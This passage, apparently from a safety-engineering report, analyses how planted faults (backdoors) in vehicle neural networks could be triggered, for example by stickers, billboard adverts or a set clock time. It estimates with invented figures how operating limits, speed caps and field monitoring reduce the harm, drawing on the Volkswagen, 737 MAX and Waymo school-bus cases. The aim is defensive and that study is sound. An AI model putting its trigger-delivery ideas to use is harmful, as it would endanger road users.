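An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a closed site could help. Suppose the network has a 1% chance of containing a planted fault, and an attacker on public roads can always present the trigger. If only one attacker in 20 can get the trigger onto the site, the chance of activation falls from 1% to 0.05%. But if a quarter of planted faults would eventually be set off by something already on the site, the chance is about 0.29%. Tests that catch four out of five of the faults in that quarter before launch would reduce this to about 0.09%,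 roughly a tenth of the risk on public roads.

### Fewer kilometres

A fleet that drives half as far in the same conditions can expect half as many accidental errors. The effect of driving less on an attack depends on whether the fleet still passes the places an attacker can reach.

In the earlier stop-sign attack, 200 of the fleet's cars passed the sticker every day, and the first crash came after 2.4 hours on average. If only 20 passed each day, the first crash would take a day on average. An attacker who could leave the sticker in place for months would still almost certainly cause a crash, and the reduction in traffic would hardly affect an attacker who followed a particular car.

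The extra time helps if the developer monitors each junction. In the earlier example, taking two hours to confirm an alert left a 64% chance of a crash. With 20 passes a day, fewer than two more cars would pass in those two hours, on average, and the chance would be about 21%. Starting a service with few vehicles can make field monitoring more effective, though it does little on its own to stop a patient attacker.

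### Lower speeds and the damage

A speed limit reduces the harm that a planted fault can cause when triggered, but it does not make it less likely that someone planted the fault or can trigger it. A vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 50 km/h has about 2.8 times the energy it has at 30 km/h.

Lower speed also gives other protective measures more time to work. Suppose the sabotaged network fails to detect a rider, but a separate radar detects the rider 20 metres ahead. The table is based on a stationary rider and a car that takes one second to react, then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is reasonable for hard braking on a dry road. An oncoming rider would leave less room.

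| Speed | Kinetic energy compared with 30 km/h | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1 | 13 m | Stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 times | 28 m | 37 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 7.1 times | 57 m | 80 km/h |

The radar prevents the collision at 30 km/h, but at 80 km/h the car reaches the rider before it begins to brake. As with the runway monitor, it does not matter whether fog or sabotage caused the error, as long as the radar works.

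Slower driving may make a fault more likely to activate, because it keeps an object in view for longer. The fault in BadDreamer worked more reliably when the rider appeared in all four of the pictures used for the prediction. When Shuai and colleagues included sequences with the rider in only some of them, the success rate fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. Even so, being able to stop in half the distance would usually justify a small increase in the chance of activation.

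Limiting the car's speed also does little to reduce the danger from other traffic. A car that drives through a stop sign at 30 km/h can still be in the path of a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. On a closed site, the operator can impose the same limit on every vehicle. On public roads, the developer could choose routes where crossing traffic is also slow.

The limit must not depend on the component that may contain the fault. A car that took its maximum speed from the sabotaged sign reader might accelerate at the junction where it should have stopped. If conventional software enforced a fixed maximum speed, the car could not exceed it, whatever the network's output. The software that keeps a car inside its permitted area also must not depend on a component that may contain the fault.

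Aircraft cannot use this measure in the same way, because an aeroplane that flies too slowly will stall. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) argues more generally that automotive guidance on ODDs cannot be applied directly to safety-critical aviation products, citing differences in regulation and aviation's strict assurance requirements. For the runway system, the closest equivalent to a lower speed would be a greater minimum height for using the network.

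## Field monitoring in three past cases: diesel emissions, the Boeing 737 MAX and Waymo school buses

If a planted fault is triggered despite limits on where and how fast a vehicle may drive, someone has to notice and respond. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's continuous safety assessment both depend on this. In the three cases below, Volkswagen deliberately hid a function in engine software, Boeing's flight-control software had a design flaw, and Waymo's robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses after an update. None of these involved a planted fault in a learned component, but they are evidence of what data from service can reveal and how quickly companies and regulators act on it.

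### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. Regulators call such software a defeat device. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008 may have had the software.

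The people who exposed the cheating did so by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. The centre tested three cars between March and May 2013 for about $69,000, a figure from slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

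For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, met the standard except on hilly rural roads. In the laboratory, the first Volkswagen emitted about half the permitted amount and the second a little over a third. The cars' diagnostic systems reported no faults.

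The researchers submitted their report on 15 May 2014. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers did not admit to the defeat device until 3 September 2015, 476 days after the report. They did so after US and California regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In January 2016, California rejected Volkswagen's plan for fixing the cars, according to EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

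The defeat device resembles a planted fault because someone put it there on purpose and official tests could not reveal it. But it made the cars behave well in one rare situation, the test, and badly almost everywhere else, so a few days on the road were enough to expose it. If Volkswagen's software had instead turned off the emission controls only when the driver pressed the pedals in a secret sequence, the road measurements would have been as clean as the laboratory ones, even over another hundred thousand kilometres.

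The West Virginia team also used its own instruments. Checking the cars' diagnostic codes would have revealed nothing, because Volkswagen wrote the software that produced them. A manufacturer that planted a fault itself would have little reason to report what its field monitoring found. When a supplier or an intruder is responsible, the manufacturer has a strong reason to investigate, but it still needs data that the saboteur did not control.

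### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators linked the accident to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

The FAA issued an airworthiness directive on 7 November. In it, the agency told pilots to review the procedure for an uncommanded nose-down movement but did not mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America (2019). Airlines could keep flying the aircraft.

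The FAA also estimated that leaving the software as it was would lead to about 15 more fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life. The record of a House Transportation Committee hearing dates this estimate to 3 December. Gizmodo puts the rate at one accident every two to three years. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA concluded 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds.

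On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first accident, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. Boeing was still reworking the flight-control system in December 2019, according to FlightGlobal.

At a steady rate of one accident every two to three years, the chance of another within 132 days would have been about 11% to 17%. The FAA's method would probably have given a lower figure for those months because the fleet was still growing. The second crash alone does not prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites unofficial industry estimates of roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights by the time of the grounding. If an average flight lasts two hours, that rate is about 1,000 times the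 limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

When the first clear sign of a fault is a crash, the regulator has to decide whether to suspend flights before it knows the cause. Indonesia's investigators published their final report in October 2019, a year after the first crash and seven months after the second (cited in House Transportation Committee, 2020). After the first crash, the FAA chose to rely on pilots as an interim measure, which is reasonable if the failure is rare and the crew can manage it.

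A planted fault need not be rare. If an attacker triggered it on 50 flights and one crew in 100 failed to react in time, the chance of at least one accident would be about 40%.

The estimated accident rate would also be a poor guide to whether to keep flying. If investigators thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that the first crash was sabotage and that the attacker would cause another within a month, that possibility alone would add 5 percentage points to the month's crash risk. The FAA's estimate of one accident every two to three years works out at 3% to 4% a month, so even a fairly weak suspicion of sabotage can matter more than the entire accidental risk.

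### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem first appeared with a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had already designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off.

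Waymo says its own field monitoring detected the first known event, on 22 September. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating on 17 October because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no reports from the manufacturer. The agency also considered earlier incidents of the same kind very likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

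The school district in Austin, Texas, had the most evidence because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that Atlanta's reports depended on someone catching a car in the act. The number of known events therefore depended heavily on where the cameras were, and Koopman asks whether districts should fit them before robotaxis arrive.

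Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. On 10 December, it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

### Violations after the fix

On 20 November, the school district wrote to Waymo that five of the 19 violations had happened after a letter of 5 November assuring the district that software updates were in place. One car had driven past a bus while a student was still in the road. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S.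 expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

The update was still being installed when those five violations occurred, so they do not show that it failed. Later violations are harder to explain that way. The district reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Others followed on 14 January and 25 March 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, included both in its inquiry.

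The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one in Waymo's recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says the car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. These preliminary findings suggest that correcting the prediction software could not have prevented every violation, and that a person meant to catch the system's mistakes can approve one instead.

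Some violations may also predate the software release that Waymo blames. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before August, the error had at least one other cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), citing the filing, reports that the total is confidential. The period after the fix was probably much longer than the period before it, so having more incidents after the fix does not show that the cars got worse. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times'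 *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The Austin figures suggest that it can take more than two months to tell whether a fix works. Before the fix, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week. There were about six weeks of school between 17 November and 14 January, excluding holidays, so we would expect about nine violations if the fix had no effect. The district reported six. If violations occur independently, a count of six or fewer would occur about 20% of the time even with an ineffective fix.

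Eight more months could show whether the violation rate had changed. Late March to early November includes about 20 weeks of school, and the old rate would have produced about 30 violations in that time. If Waymo's claim of no citations is accurate and the cameras kept working, something must have changed. For a planted fault, eight months without a failure after a repair would be much weaker evidence, because the attacker may have taken down the sticker that triggers it.

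### What a pause would have cost

Waymo had good arguments for staying on the road. It told CBS News that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, replacing robotaxi rides with human driving could injure more people than the school-bus problem. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo also said that it handled thousands of school bus encounters safely every week, and better than human drivers did. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither Waymo nor Koopman has published enough data to settle which record is better.

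But the district had asked for a pause only during school bus hours, and Koopman mentions other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Waymo knew the condition in which its cars failed, so it could have adopted a narrow restriction. If it had agreed to the pause on 20 November, it could have avoided most of the later violations in Austin without knowing whether the cause was the software, the remote staff or both.

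After an attack with a planted fault, the developer might know only that a car drove through a stop sign. Until it identified the sticker, it could not restrict the cars so narrowly and would have to keep them away from that junction, turn off the sign reader or suspend the whole service. Arguments based on the fleet's average safety would also be much weaker.

### How long correction took

The cases ended in different kinds of action, so the day counts in this table are only roughly comparable.

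| | Volkswagen diesels | Boeing 737 MAX | Waymo school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible before harm | Nothing in the laboratory; excess emissions on ordinary roads | No warning clear enough to stop flights | Cars passing stopped buses without hitting anyone |
| Who noticed | University researchers | The FAA and investigators, after a crash | Bus cameras, the media and Waymo's own monitoring |
| Days to correction | 476 from the report to the admission, with no approved repair yet | 135 from the first crash to the US grounding | 56 from the first known event to full installation of the fix |
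| Events in between | Excess pollution from up to 482,000 US cars | A second crash, with 157 deaths | 12 citations by Waymo's count, with more violations after the fix |

Waymo's 56 days are the best result of the three, and its field monitoring did what the standards call for. A near miss led engineers to a weakness before anyone was hurt. The monitoring worked because the cars had encountered many stopped buses and most of the errors were harmless. The logs must also have contained much of what the engineers needed, since the cars had detected the buses and slowed for them, whereas a sabotaged sign reader might leave no such record.

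Even 56 days would be too slow for the two-fault fleet described earlier, in which the planted fault caused its first crash after 2.4 hours on average. Most of Waymo's delay came before it had a fix to install. It took 38 days from the first known event to reach the decision, and another 18 to finish the installation. A developer facing an attack would need to stop the cars before looking for the cause.

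### A trigger shown to many vehicles at once

None of the three cases covers a fault triggered in many vehicles at the same time. Bad weather may be the closest accidental equivalent. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. A single storm could put many cars with this weakness in that situation within an hour. An attacker could also set off a fault in many cars at once by hiding its trigger in an advertisement shown on electronic billboards across several cities.

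Suppose 3,000 cars share a sabotaged network. Each car passes one of the billboards once every ten hours on average, and one pass in 20 leads to a crash. The fleet would have about 15 crashes an hour at first, with the first after about four minutes. The table shows how the total depends on when the company stops the cars. In the last column, half of the cars use a second network that does not contain the fault. The figures are invented, except for the 12 days Waymo took to install its school-bus fix.

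| Time until the fleet stops | Crashes, one shared network | Crashes, two independent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | about 7 | about 4 |
| 2 hours | about 30 | about 15 |
| 1 day | about 340 | about 170 |
| 12 days | about 2,300 | about 1,150 |

Stopping the fleet within half an hour would prevent 98% of the first day's crashes. A large attack would also be easier to recognise, because several similar crashes in different cities within half an hour would be harder to dismiss as ordinary errors than one car running a stop sign.

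The benefit disappears if every car meets the trigger in the same minute. A network that receives the date and time could have a fault that is triggered at 8:30 on a particular morning. With the same 1 in 20 chance of a crash, about 150 cars would crash before anyone could respond. Developers can prevent this kind of fault by not giving the network a clock. If it needs one, they can test it with every minute of the coming year, only 525,600 settings, but these tests could miss a fault that also needs a particular picture.

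Using two networks halves the number of crashes only if they are independent. It doubles part of the development work and gives saboteurs a second network to attack. But once the company has worked out which network is faulty, it can keep half of the service running.

### Giving the order to stop

Waymo is well placed to suspend its fleet because it owns every affected vehicle and knows which software each one runs. A carmaker has less control over cars it has sold. Even if it can disable a driving function remotely, some cars may be out of contact, and owners may depend on their cars. An aviation regulator can ground aircraft that many airlines own, but those already in the air still have to land, possibly with the suspect component.

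The order must also be safe to carry out. If 3,000 cars stopped where they were, they could block ambulances, as stranded robotaxis in San Francisco have done. The cars would need to pull over using components that do not share the suspected fault, or wait for someone to move them. A fleet of 20,000 would require far more people and parking space. Waymo is planning a fleet of that size, according to press reports linked by Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

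Returning to an older software version might restore service sooner. Waymo's account suggests that reverting to the release before 20 August would have removed the behaviour it identified, though not any earlier cause. After sabotage, an older version is safe only if it predates the fault. Companies often release updates to a few cars first to catch problems, but a planted fault could pass through every stage without causing an error.

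The Austin dispute suggests that deciding to pause may be harder than the engineering. The school district could ask Waymo to pause but had no power to order it. Four days after the district's letter, an NHTSA official was still asking Waymo by email whether it had paused or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stand down, and whether outsiders should take part in the decision.

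A developer could agree on those criteria with its regulator before launch. For instance, the developer might stop every car that uses a given network if two of them run stop signs within an hour for no known reason. Such a rule would sometimes stop a fleet that had no fault, and an attacker could trigger it to shut down the service. But four false alarms a year, each taking six hours to clear, would stop the service for a total of 24 hours, or about 0.3% of the year.
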